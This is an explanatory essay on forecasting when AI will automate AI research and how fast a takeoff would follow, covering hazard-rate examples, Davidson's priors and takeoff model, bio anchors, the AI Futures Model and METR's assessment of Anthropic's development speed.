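In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord examines Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The mode was 2028, yet Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who understood this distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such an AI would arrive. Ord considers that a fairer summary than "four years", which he thinks most people would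 hear as three to five.

The same forecast, divided by American presidential terms, gave 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. On Kokotajlo's numbers, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) likewise chose their most likely year, although their medians were later.

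Reporting only a late median can also leave out an early risk. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2040 for full automation. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that he also sees about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. The two forecasts are for different milestones, but a minister who heard only the 2040 median would be unlikely to guess the 20% figure.

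The probability assigned to "never" also needs a definition, since it could cover a physical limit, a lasting ban or a collapse of the industry. The AI Futures Project now conditions its forecasts on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone forecasting the actual date has to account for the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

### A forecast from two hypotheses

Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether current methods are enough to reach ignition or something important is missing. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, names some things that might be missing, such as original insight and the ability to learn from few examples.

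The forecaster turns each view into a hazard rate, the probability that ignition comes in the next year if it hasn't already. The hazard rate is 40% a year if current methods suffice and 4% if they don't. The forecaster gives each view a probability of 50%, so the chance of ignition in year one is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 4% = 22%.

For later years, it is easier to calculate the chance that ignition has not happened yet. After n years this is 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.96ⁿ, and the rest of the forecast can be derived from it.

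| Year | Chance of ignition in this year, seen from the start | Chance if nothing has happened before this year | Chance of ignition by the end of this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 14% | 18% | 36% |
| 3 | 9% | 14% | 45% |
| 4 | 6% | 11% | 51% |
| 5 | 4% | 9% | 55% |
| 10 | 2% | 5% | 66% |
| 20 | 1% | 4% | 78% |

The mode is year one and the median falls in year four, but there is a 34% chance that ignition has not happened after ten years and a 10% chance that it has not happened after about forty. The mean is nearly 14 years, more than three times the median. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth compounds, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median may not be very informative for decisions.

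Another forecaster might be certain that the hazard rate is 16% a year, which also puts the median in year four. But this forecaster gives ignition a 16% chance of happening in year one, instead of 22%, and only a 17% chance of not happening within ten years, half the figure in the example. The two forecasters share a median but disagree about the chances of early ignition and of a long delay, and a planner has to worry about both.

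If the first forecaster sets aside 10% for "never", taken equally from the two hypotheses, the chance of ignition in year one falls only slightly, to 20%, but the median moves to year six. The chance of no ignition within ten years rises to 40%. The mean wait becomes infinite, as it does with any chance of "never".

### When a quiet period should lengthen the forecast

A forecaster might start by giving equal probability to current methods being sufficient for ignition and to their being insufficient. Suppose the chance of ignition each year is 40% if they suffice and 4% if they don't. The probability of three years without ignition is then 0.6³, or about 22%, in the first case and 0.96³, or about 88%, in the second. If three years do pass without ignition, the forecaster should lower the probability that current methods suffice from 50% to 22 ÷ (22 + 88), or about 20%. The chance of ignition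 in the next year is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4%, or about 11%.

The median moves by much more than three years, from year four to year 15, which is now twelve years away. The forecaster has only applied the original numbers consistently, though outsiders may see someone who keeps postponing a failed prophecy. The forecast has also become wider, with its 90% point now about 52 years away instead of 40. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says it might likewise become less confident if dates turn out to be later, because the probability would spread over more years in the right tail.

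A forecaster learns nothing from years without ignition if she was already certain of the hazard rate. If she is certain it is 4% a year, she should always place the median in the seventeenth year from now. She also learns nothing if both hypotheses she is weighing predicted no ignition in those years. For example, she might give even odds that current methods suffice, but only in data centres that will open in year four. Three years without ignition would leave the odds at 50:50, but if current methods do suffice, ignition would be three years closer.

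AI could still have made progress during the three quiet years. If its help to researchers had doubled each year, this could be stronger evidence for current methods than the absence of ignition was against them.

Ryan Greenblatt made such a revision in 2025. In January he saw reasons to expect unusually fast progress that year. By August progress had been somewhat faster than the historical trend, with no very large jumps. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Automation by the early dates had depended on a jump, whereas steady progress was still quite favorable to automation by the later ones.

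He later reversed the cut after AIs began to complete huge programming tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. The reversal doesn't mean the earlier cut was a mistake, since he had different evidence at the time.

### Extending a trend

The hazard rates of 40% and 4% were invented, but a real forecast needs a source for its numbers. Many current forecasts extend a trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, favour the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They subtract 1 from the speed-up factor, so that no help counts as zero, and look at how quickly the remainder doubles.

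In the simple version, Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The quantity that doubles is the speed-up minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give the spring of 2030. A forecaster can turn this into a distribution by giving each input a range and repeating the calculation many times.

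The distribution will still be too narrow if it leaves out the chance that the method is wrong. Brendan Halstead found the group's full model too confident when it gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project reports that he lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems. By November the evidence had shifted toward earlier dates, and Lifland and colleagues all expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

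The forecast also depends on which past years are used to estimate the growth rate, as Cotra found with METR's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI completes half the time. At the start of 2026, the best measured time horizon for software tasks was about five hours. Growth at the average rate since 2019 would give about 16 hours by the end of the year, the rate since 2024 about 43, and the rate in 2025 alone about 54. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. After a new model reached about 12 hours in February, she guessed in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

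Growth in training computation may also slow. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge share of the world's new chips by 2030, after which companies could no longer add computation so quickly by taking chips from other industries. That would make the hazard rate rise for a few years and then fall. Two constant hazard rates can only approximate this pattern.

### Reference classes and Davidson's priors

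A forecaster who distrusts trends can ask how often things have happened in a reference class of comparable cases. Davidson (2021) used this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard once a year how many researchers and how much computation the field had, and that AGI had not yet arrived.

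He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each year counts as an attempt, 64 failed years give AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research, which is absurd.

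Davidson chose the first-year chance of AGI by looking at reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He favoured a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In his preferred version, a first-year chance of 1/X falls to 1/(X + n) after n years without success, so a forecaster who thought early success unlikely should revise the forecast less when it doesn't happen. With X = 300, the chance falls only from 1/300 to 1/364 after 64 such years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Under Laplace's rule, it falls from 1/2 to 1/66 over the same 64 years.

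The estimate rose when he counted attempts by research effort or computation instead of calendar years, because he expected both to grow fast. His central figures were 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computation. He weighted these versions together, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at about 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that a "first trial" has no clear meaning for AGI, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson defends the repeated trials as a convenient way to generate a distribution over how much effort AGI will take, and says nobody has to believe in them literally. This justifies the mathematics but doesn't help anyone choose X, which affects the result more than any other input.

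The method was meant as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at AI's progress. So much evidence has accumulated since 2020 that the starting point now matters little, and Davidson no longer relies on it. His 2023 model, which included AI's contribution to AI research, gave a median date of 2043 for AGI. By September 2026, he was arguing that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent one, according to Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page.

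### What went wrong with biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" was the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how it worked and why its date no longer seems plausible. Cotra estimated how much computation training an AGI would take, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of a human brain and the computation performed by all the brains in evolutionary history. She weighted each comparison, projected the growth of effective compute, and estimated when there would be enough to train an AGI. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

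Cotra's worst error was underestimating algorithmic progress, though critics mostly attacked the strange comparisons. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. At those constant rates, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in 12 years instead of 22, whereas misjudging the brain's computing power by a factor of ten shifts the date by less than two years. When an analyst put the newer growth figures into Davidson's 2023 model, which had inherited the same error, its date for AGI moved to 2030.

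Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, where much of the easy progress had already happened. Yet her forecast hardly reflected this uncertainty, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median in early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, traced this to the model's use of single values for key growth rates where it should have used ranges.

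She had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022. In March 2026 she put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of that year at 10% and thought it much more likely within three to five years. She could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out in the near term. Paul Christiano, another long-standing forecaster, was also surprised. Wiblin quotes him as writing that same month that the world was around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021.

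### Whether a wide forecast says anything

A forecast stretching from next year to after 2050 can still be informative, though Ord's policymaker might well complain that it is an excuse for saying nothing. The forecast in the two-hypothesis example contradicts two popular positions. It gives a 55% chance that ignition will happen within five years and a 34% chance that it will not happen within ten, so anyone who accepts it can neither dismiss the near future nor abandon slower work.

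Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance that AI will transform the world before then at 1 in 5, a figure he could not have derived from his median of 2038 alone. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

People do use uncertainty as an excuse to carry on as usual, though, and *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists this as a common error. Alexander calls a version of it the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is concluding that everything will be fine because a forecast could be wrong. Ord compares it to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. The mistake in each case is ignoring part of the distribution, which is hardly a reason not to have one.

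The complaint has more force for checking forecasts, because neither outcome in year one would refute a forecaster who had said 22%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate against, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND. Forecasters can partly make up for this by also predicting nearer events. Cotra, for example, gave a fairly wide range for time horizons and could see within two months that it was too low.

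### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Others object that a figure like 22% is falsely precise. It is exact only because someone chose 40%, 4% and 50% as inputs. Greenblatt says his guesses are unstable on reflection, and Davidson's 8% could have been 1% or 18%. A modeller commenting on *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* once found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. The modeller reported this in the introduction and focused on a flowchart of possible pathways and responses.

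A less drastic alternative is to give a range of probabilities, known as an imprecise probability. The forecaster in the example might be willing to say only that the chance that current methods suffice is between 30% and 70%. The chance of ignition in year one is then between 15% and 29%. This range describes the forecaster's beliefs more honestly, but it has a drawback.

Suppose a laboratory can spend $10 million on a security measure that would prevent a $50 million loss if ignition comes in year one, and would otherwise be useless. The measure is worth buying if the chance of ignition in year one is above 20%, so the laboratory should buy it if the forecast is 22%. If the forecast is a range of 15% to 29%, the expected saving is between about $7.5 million and $14.5 million, which could be less or more than the measure costs. The laboratory then needs another rule to decide, and either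 of two possible rules would have it act on a single probability that nobody has defended. If it guards against the worst case in the range, it acts as if the chance were 29%. If it buys only what pays off across the whole range, it acts as if the chance were 15%.

A very wide range also prevents learning. After three quiet years, the range of 30% to 70% for current methods falls to 9% to 36%, and the hazard for the next year is between 7% and 17%. But a forecaster who began with the full range from 0% to 100% would keep it however many quiet years passed, because such evidence moves neither end, and the hazard would stay between 4% and 40%.

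The exact probability doesn't matter when every probability in the range supports the same choice. If the security measure cost $5 million, it would be worth buying at any probability above 10%, and the laboratory could buy it without agreeing on an exact figure. At $20 million, it would be worth buying only at a probability above 40%, and the laboratory could turn it down without agreeing on one. A forecaster can therefore give planners a central estimate to act on and a range for checking which decisions depend on that estimate.

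## Forecasting the date and the speed together

A forecaster can't work out how likely a fast takeoff is to begin soon from separate distributions for the date of ignition and the length of the takeoff, however careful each one is. The probability also depends on whether early ignition and a fast takeoff tend to occur together.

### Four combinations

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to early ignition, meaning within five years, and a 50% chance to a fast takeoff. If the date and speed are independent, the probability of early ignition followed by a fast takeoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and the other three combinations are equally likely. But a fast takeoff could be more likely or less likely if ignition comes early.

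| | No link | Early tends to mean fast | Early tends to mean slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and fast | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Early and slow | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Late and fast | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Late and slow | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a fast takeoff if ignition is early | 50% | 80% | 20% |

Every column agrees with both of her forecasts, which are compatible with any probability from 0% to 50% for the early and fast combination. The probabilities for all the combinations of date and speed make up a joint distribution, and one with four cells, like this, is about the simplest possible.

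Suppose the $10 million security measure the laboratory is considering would prevent the $50 million loss only if ignition is early and the takeoff is fast. The expected saving is $12.5 million if date and speed are unrelated, $20 million if early ignition tends to go with a fast takeoff, and $5 million if it tends to go with a slow one. The laboratory should buy the measure in the first two cases but not in the third, although the separate forecasts of date and speed are the same in all three.

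The link also affects how soon superintelligence might arrive. If ignition comes after either 2 or 10 years and the takeoff lasts either 1 or 6 years, the average wait for superintelligence is 9.5 years in every column of the table. But the chance that it arrives within five years is the probability of the early and fast cell, which ranges from 10% to 40%.

Subtracting the median start date of a takeoff from its median end date doesn't reliably give its median length. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview that used forecasts from early in the year, Lifland put his medians at about 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2036 for superintelligence, but his median for the time between them was two years. He attributed a similar mismatch between other milestones to the long tails of the distributions. For example, suppose the wait for ignition is 2, 4 or 10 years and the takeoff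 lasts 1, 2 or 6 years, with all values equally likely and the two independent. Adding each wait to each takeoff gives nine possible arrival times, with a median of 8 years. This is four years after the median ignition, even though the median takeoff lasts two years.

### Why the link could run either way

Early ignition and a fast takeoff might go together because the same fact could cause both. If AI research is easy to automate, AI will start speeding it up sooner and will probably speed it up more. Davidson adds that if AGI needs relatively little computation, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's AI chips when takeoff begins. A company can increase its share much faster than anyone can build chip factories, so progress could jump. If AGI needs an enormous amount of computation, companies will already have made most of that increase.

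Kokotajlo raised the opposite possibility in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model. Part of him expected a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of hardware by then and the first methods to cross the threshold would use it inefficiently.

If takeoff starts later, more chips will be available, but their number will probably be growing more slowly. Suppose a laboratory's hardware grows 2.6-fold a year until the start of 2029 and 1.5-fold a year afterwards. If its takeoff begins at the start of 2037 instead of 2028, the laboratory will have 67 times as much hardware at that point, but its hardware will grow by only 50% over the following year instead of 160%. The delay therefore makes the takeoff faster if it can run on existing chips, but slower if it needs new ones.

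Which of these happens depends largely on why ignition was late. If AI needed all those chips to reach ignition, there will be few to spare. But if researchers were missing an idea, and the chips were already there when they found it, the takeoff could be sudden.

A forecaster who averages over the possible reasons for a delay may see little link between the date of ignition and the speed of takeoff. Suppose a fast takeoff follows early ignition 60% of the time. After late ignition, its chance is 10% if chips were the obstacle and 70% if an idea was missing. If the two obstacles are equally likely, the average for late ignition is 40%. If early and late ignition are also equally likely, the chance of both early ignition and a fast takeoff is 30%, not much more than the 25% it would be if date and speed were independent. But if five years pass without ignition, it becomes very important to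 find out which obstacle is causing the delay.

### Davidson's 2023 model

To estimate the link, modellers need a simulation that derives the date and the speed from the same inputs. A model of speed alone can't do this. For example, the model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts once AI has automated AI research and holds hardware constant, so it can't account for hardware growing faster during an early takeoff than during a late one.

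Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy simulated investment, hardware, algorithms and automation together. In his model, takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year. The start of takeoff differs from ignition because AI may already be doing much of the work in AI research by then.

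Davidson first estimated how many times as much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all the tasks as one that can do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000, though he found anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. He drew partly on the step from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3, whose training run was about 300 times as large. He guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, making the gap 300 × 300, or 90,000-fold. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of only about a hundredfold.

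The simulation then moves forward in small steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the money spent on the run, the computation that a dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. AI then contributes to research on chips and algorithms and to the wider economy, and a richer economy spends more on training. These effects raise effective compute at the next step.

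Partial automation can have a large effect in this model. If AI takes over half the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles total output. Output can rise further because AI can do far more of its tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit the gain. With Davidson's guess about the strength of this bottleneck, the total gain is between 2-fold and 8-fold when AI does half the tasks, and between 4-fold and 64-fold when it does three-quarters.

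His estimate of the takeoff changed a good deal as he added to the calculation:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple growth in human investment, with no help from AI | 8 years |
| The same, with more of the practical bottlenecks | 12 years |
| Full model with AI's help, using his best guess for each input | 5 years |
| Median when the inputs vary at random | 3 years |

In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI reports that it programmed the model and ran the simulations. The middle 80% of the random runs had takeoffs of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median takeoff across the random runs is shorter than the takeoff in the best-guess run, partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. For example, if AGI needs only 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's largest training run, the compute gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can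 do 100% can't be 10,000-fold.

The model therefore links the speed of takeoff to the date of AGI. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson writes that if AGI needed about 100,000 times less computation than his median estimate, it would come sooner, and he would put the probability of a takeoff of less than a year at about 40%, compared with a little over 20% under his original estimate.

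The size of the gap has the opposite effect. If the gap is smaller but AGI needs the same amount of computation, AI reaches the 20% level later. The takeoff is shorter, but AGI also arrives later because weaker AIs do less to speed up research beforehand. So even in this one model, the link between date and speed depends on which input the forecaster is unsure about.

The dates from 2023 are outdated. In the model, investors "wake up" to AI's potential at a single moment, which Davidson guessed would come around 2034. Alexander thought this was far too late when he reviewed the model on Astral Codex Ten soon after it came out.

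### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model uses the same formulas throughout, but its forecast passes through three stages as different skills become important. In the first, AI does a growing share of the coding until it becomes an Automated Coder.

The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The original version scored a median researcher at 1 and a top researcher at 3.7, so an experiment chosen by the top researcher was worth 3.7 times as much. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI judgement replaces that of each researcher whose taste it overtakes. An AI whose taste matches that of the best researchers is a Superhuman AI Researcher.

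In the third stage, AI's taste keeps improving while new ideas get harder to find. Let *m* be the number of times that taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and let β measure how much harder research gets. If nothing else improved, the time AI took to double its speed-up of research would change by this factor from one doubling to the next:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, β was 0.315 and *m* was 0.248, so b was 1.2 and each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings also slow down in the simple growth equation when the exponent r is below 1. But Lifland was so unsure of the inputs that the doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. Many of the other simulations still reached superintelligence fairly quickly because the laboratory kept getting more chips.

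The model can't give dates without an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Nobody can measure that yet, so the modellers extend a trend until it reaches the level they would expect of an Automated Coder. They originally used METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. Lifland thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of well over a century of human work, and Kokotajlo thought three years would be enough. A commenter called both figures overkill, and Kokotajlo agreed about the longer one. He later cut his own figure to one year because a new coding model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

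Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, so that the horizon becomes infinite by some finite date. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system and must have a finite time horizon. Kokotajlo replied that the horizon is the length of task beyond which one would be better off hiring a person, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

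That seems right, but another commenter found a subtler problem. The argument shows how the measure must behave as AI improves, but not how soon AI will improve. Yet in the model, it brings forward the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder. One of the modellers replied that a very long time horizon would be direct evidence of an Automated Coder. This only partly answers the objection, because a trend can curve upwards on one measure of ability and be straight on another.

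Partly because of such disputes, Lifland and colleagues added two more trends in August 2026. The one they now favour is coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up programmers. They have a clearer idea of the uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of its time horizon, although uplift is harder to measure. The other trend is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is a less direct sign of coding ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

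The three trends gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the modellers found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured inputs that fit their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the output of the simpler uplift calculation before he set his uplift inputs.

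### From random draws to a joint distribution

Each run of a simulation produces both a start date and a takeoff length. Modellers repeat the simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs, and the share of runs with both an early start and a fast takeoff is the joint probability of those two outcomes.

The date and the speed are linked when the same input affects both. Suppose the wait for ignition depends on the general rate of progress and on how far away ignition is. Suppose also that the length of the takeoff depends on the same rate and on how far superintelligence lies beyond ignition. If the three inputs are independent, equally uncertain and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the two lengths of time have a correlation of 0.5. A third of the runs are then early and fast, a third are late and slow, and a sixth fall in each of the two mixed cells. The early and fast cell would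 reach 40%, as in the first table, only with a very strong correlation of about 0.8.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model also linked earlier automation of coding to faster takeoff. In 17% of all runs, b was below 0.7, which makes for a very fast takeoff, compared with 35% of the runs in which AI mastered coding in 2027. One reason is that some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after AI masters coding. The modellers also specified that when AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste tends to improve quickly too. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the simulation isn't independent evidence for the link.

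A later start also appears to lengthen the takeoff, because the laboratory's hardware grows more slowly by then. A commenter noticed that changing the growth of the time horizon lengthened the takeoff from 2.7 years to more than four, although the horizon is supposed to matter only before the Automated Coder arrives. One of the modellers then delayed the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040 in two different ways, and the takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. The late start was therefore apparently responsible for most of the change.

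If the date and the speed are linked, a forecaster who revises the date should usually revise the speed too. For example, a forecaster might start with the column of the first table in which early tends to mean fast, then raise the chance of late ignition from 50% to 60%. The early cells shrink by a fifth, to 32% and 8%, and the late cells grow by a fifth, to 12% and 48%. The chance of a fast takeoff falls from 50% to 44% without any new evidence about takeoffs. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead did something similar for his August 2026 forecast. He reweighted simulated runs until their dates matched his beliefs, which kept each simulated takeoff paired with its date.

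### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input and records how far the answer moves. In the original AI Futures Model, the arrival date of the Automated Coder depended heavily on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. Thomas Kwa of METR found that this input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence was most sensitive to how quickly research taste improves with effective compute. Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had studied that relationship publicly. Because the date and the speed depend most on different inputs, even a precise forecast of the date would leave much of the uncertainty about the takeoff's speed unresolved.

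Kwa built a simpler model, with 8 inputs instead of 33 and no time horizons. In his model, AI never automates all of AI research, and people do whatever remains. Their effort goes twice as far when AI does half the work and a hundred times as far when it does 99%. In the median run, AI passes 99% in 2032. The inputs that delay this most are how quickly better algorithms get harder to find and how much more capable AI must become to automate more tasks. Kwa found that both would have to be high to push the date beyond 2036. However, his model is of little use for forecasting takeoff because it doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill.

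Alexander changed the inputs of Davidson's model. The date of AGI moved easily, but an explosion of some kind was hard to eliminate. It disappeared if adding more researchers hardly helped, or if the tasks that AI couldn't do delayed everything else. It also disappeared with the model's preset of conservative values, even after he returned those two inputs to normal, and he couldn't find a single input responsible for this. An analysis that changes one input at a time can easily miss such a combined effect.

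Alexander was also suspicious more generally of models with so many inputs. On Astral Codex Ten, he describes how a modeller who gets an absurd answer reconsiders the inputs, and may keep doing so until the answer matches what people already believe. Davidson's median date of 2043 closely matched prevailing opinion at the time. Alexander was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, because there was no prevailing opinion for it to match.

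### What every run has in common

Random draws cover uncertainty about the inputs, but every run uses the same equations, so more runs won't correct for anything the equations leave out.

The spread of a model's runs can mislead readers about how uncertain the date is, as the AI Futures Project learned from the earlier model it published with *AI 2027*. With median inputs, that model predicted that AI would master coding in January 2027, whereas the December 2025 model predicted December 2031. (The group has since moved its dates much earlier.) New estimates of the inputs explained only about one year of the five-year difference, and slower expected growth in hardware and staff explained another. The other three years came from changes to the model itself, which now properly accounted for research getting harder, included the chips needed for experiments, and no longer had a bug that exaggerated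 AI's help.

Forecasts of takeoff speed have changed for similar reasons. In August 2026 the modellers added the time a laboratory needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, an overview of its forecasting work, lists a July 2026 report on another possible source of delay. Limits on how much work automated researchers can do in parallel could delay runaway growth, even if there are millions of them.

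The equations may also fail beyond the range where anyone has tested them. A commenter noted that the AI Futures Model multiplies the value of research taste by 3.7 for roughly every three standard deviations above the median researcher. An AI nine standard deviations above the median would then choose experiments about 50 times as well, and the commenter had no idea whether that was possible. One of the modellers replied that the full model caps taste, and that a survey of 12 people roughly supported the rule within the human range. But most of a takeoff happens outside that range, where the survey provides little evidence.

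Another commenter doubted that taste is a general ability. On this view, researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and it goes out of date as the field changes. A shortage of chips would then slow the improvement of taste as well as the experiments, so a takeoff driven by taste alone would be less likely than the model suggests.

Davidson's model assumes that enough computation would have produced AGI even with the methods of 2020. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect a more sudden takeoff, think that someone might discover a new kind of AI that makes estimates of the required computation irrelevant. They often point to human evolution, in which a species that could eventually build nuclear weapons emerged from apes that were not very different. Davidson's simulation can't represent a jump like that, so he used his own judgment to adjust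 the results for it and for delays in training and using new AI. The middle 80% of takeoffs lasts from 0.3 to 20 years in his personal forecast, compared with 0.8 to 12.5 years in the simulation.

Lifland also adjusted his results. In December 2025, he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. But he raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, because the model left out AI's help with chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The two changes shift probability towards late ignition and a fast takeoff, a combination that the model's link between date and speed makes less likely. A reader who saw only the simulated runs would therefore underestimate how seriously Lifland takes this combination.

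Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies challenge the assumptions of influential models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with what happens. One such check is to run the AI Futures Model without the assumed correlation between coding ability and research taste. If very fast takeoffs were still about twice as common among the early runs, other parts of the model would explain the link between early dates and fast takeoffs. If the difference mostly disappeared, it would mainly reflect the modellers' belief that the two abilities are correlated.

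## How far new evidence should move a forecast

Forecasters have to revise their views of ignition and takeoff when they learn more about how much AI is already speeding up AI research. The largest revisions of 2026 followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as it used to. Within two weeks, several prominent forecasters had moved their dates earlier, some by a year or more. A forecaster should revise less if such a finding was likely even under her old view, or if she already knew much of it.

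### What METR found at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

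METR learned how the unreleased models scored and when most employees got access to them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the models. The access dates matter because a model the public doesn't yet know about can help build its successor.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Many readers saw a simpler version in an Associated Press story, carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which said that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

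Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of question difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

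The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

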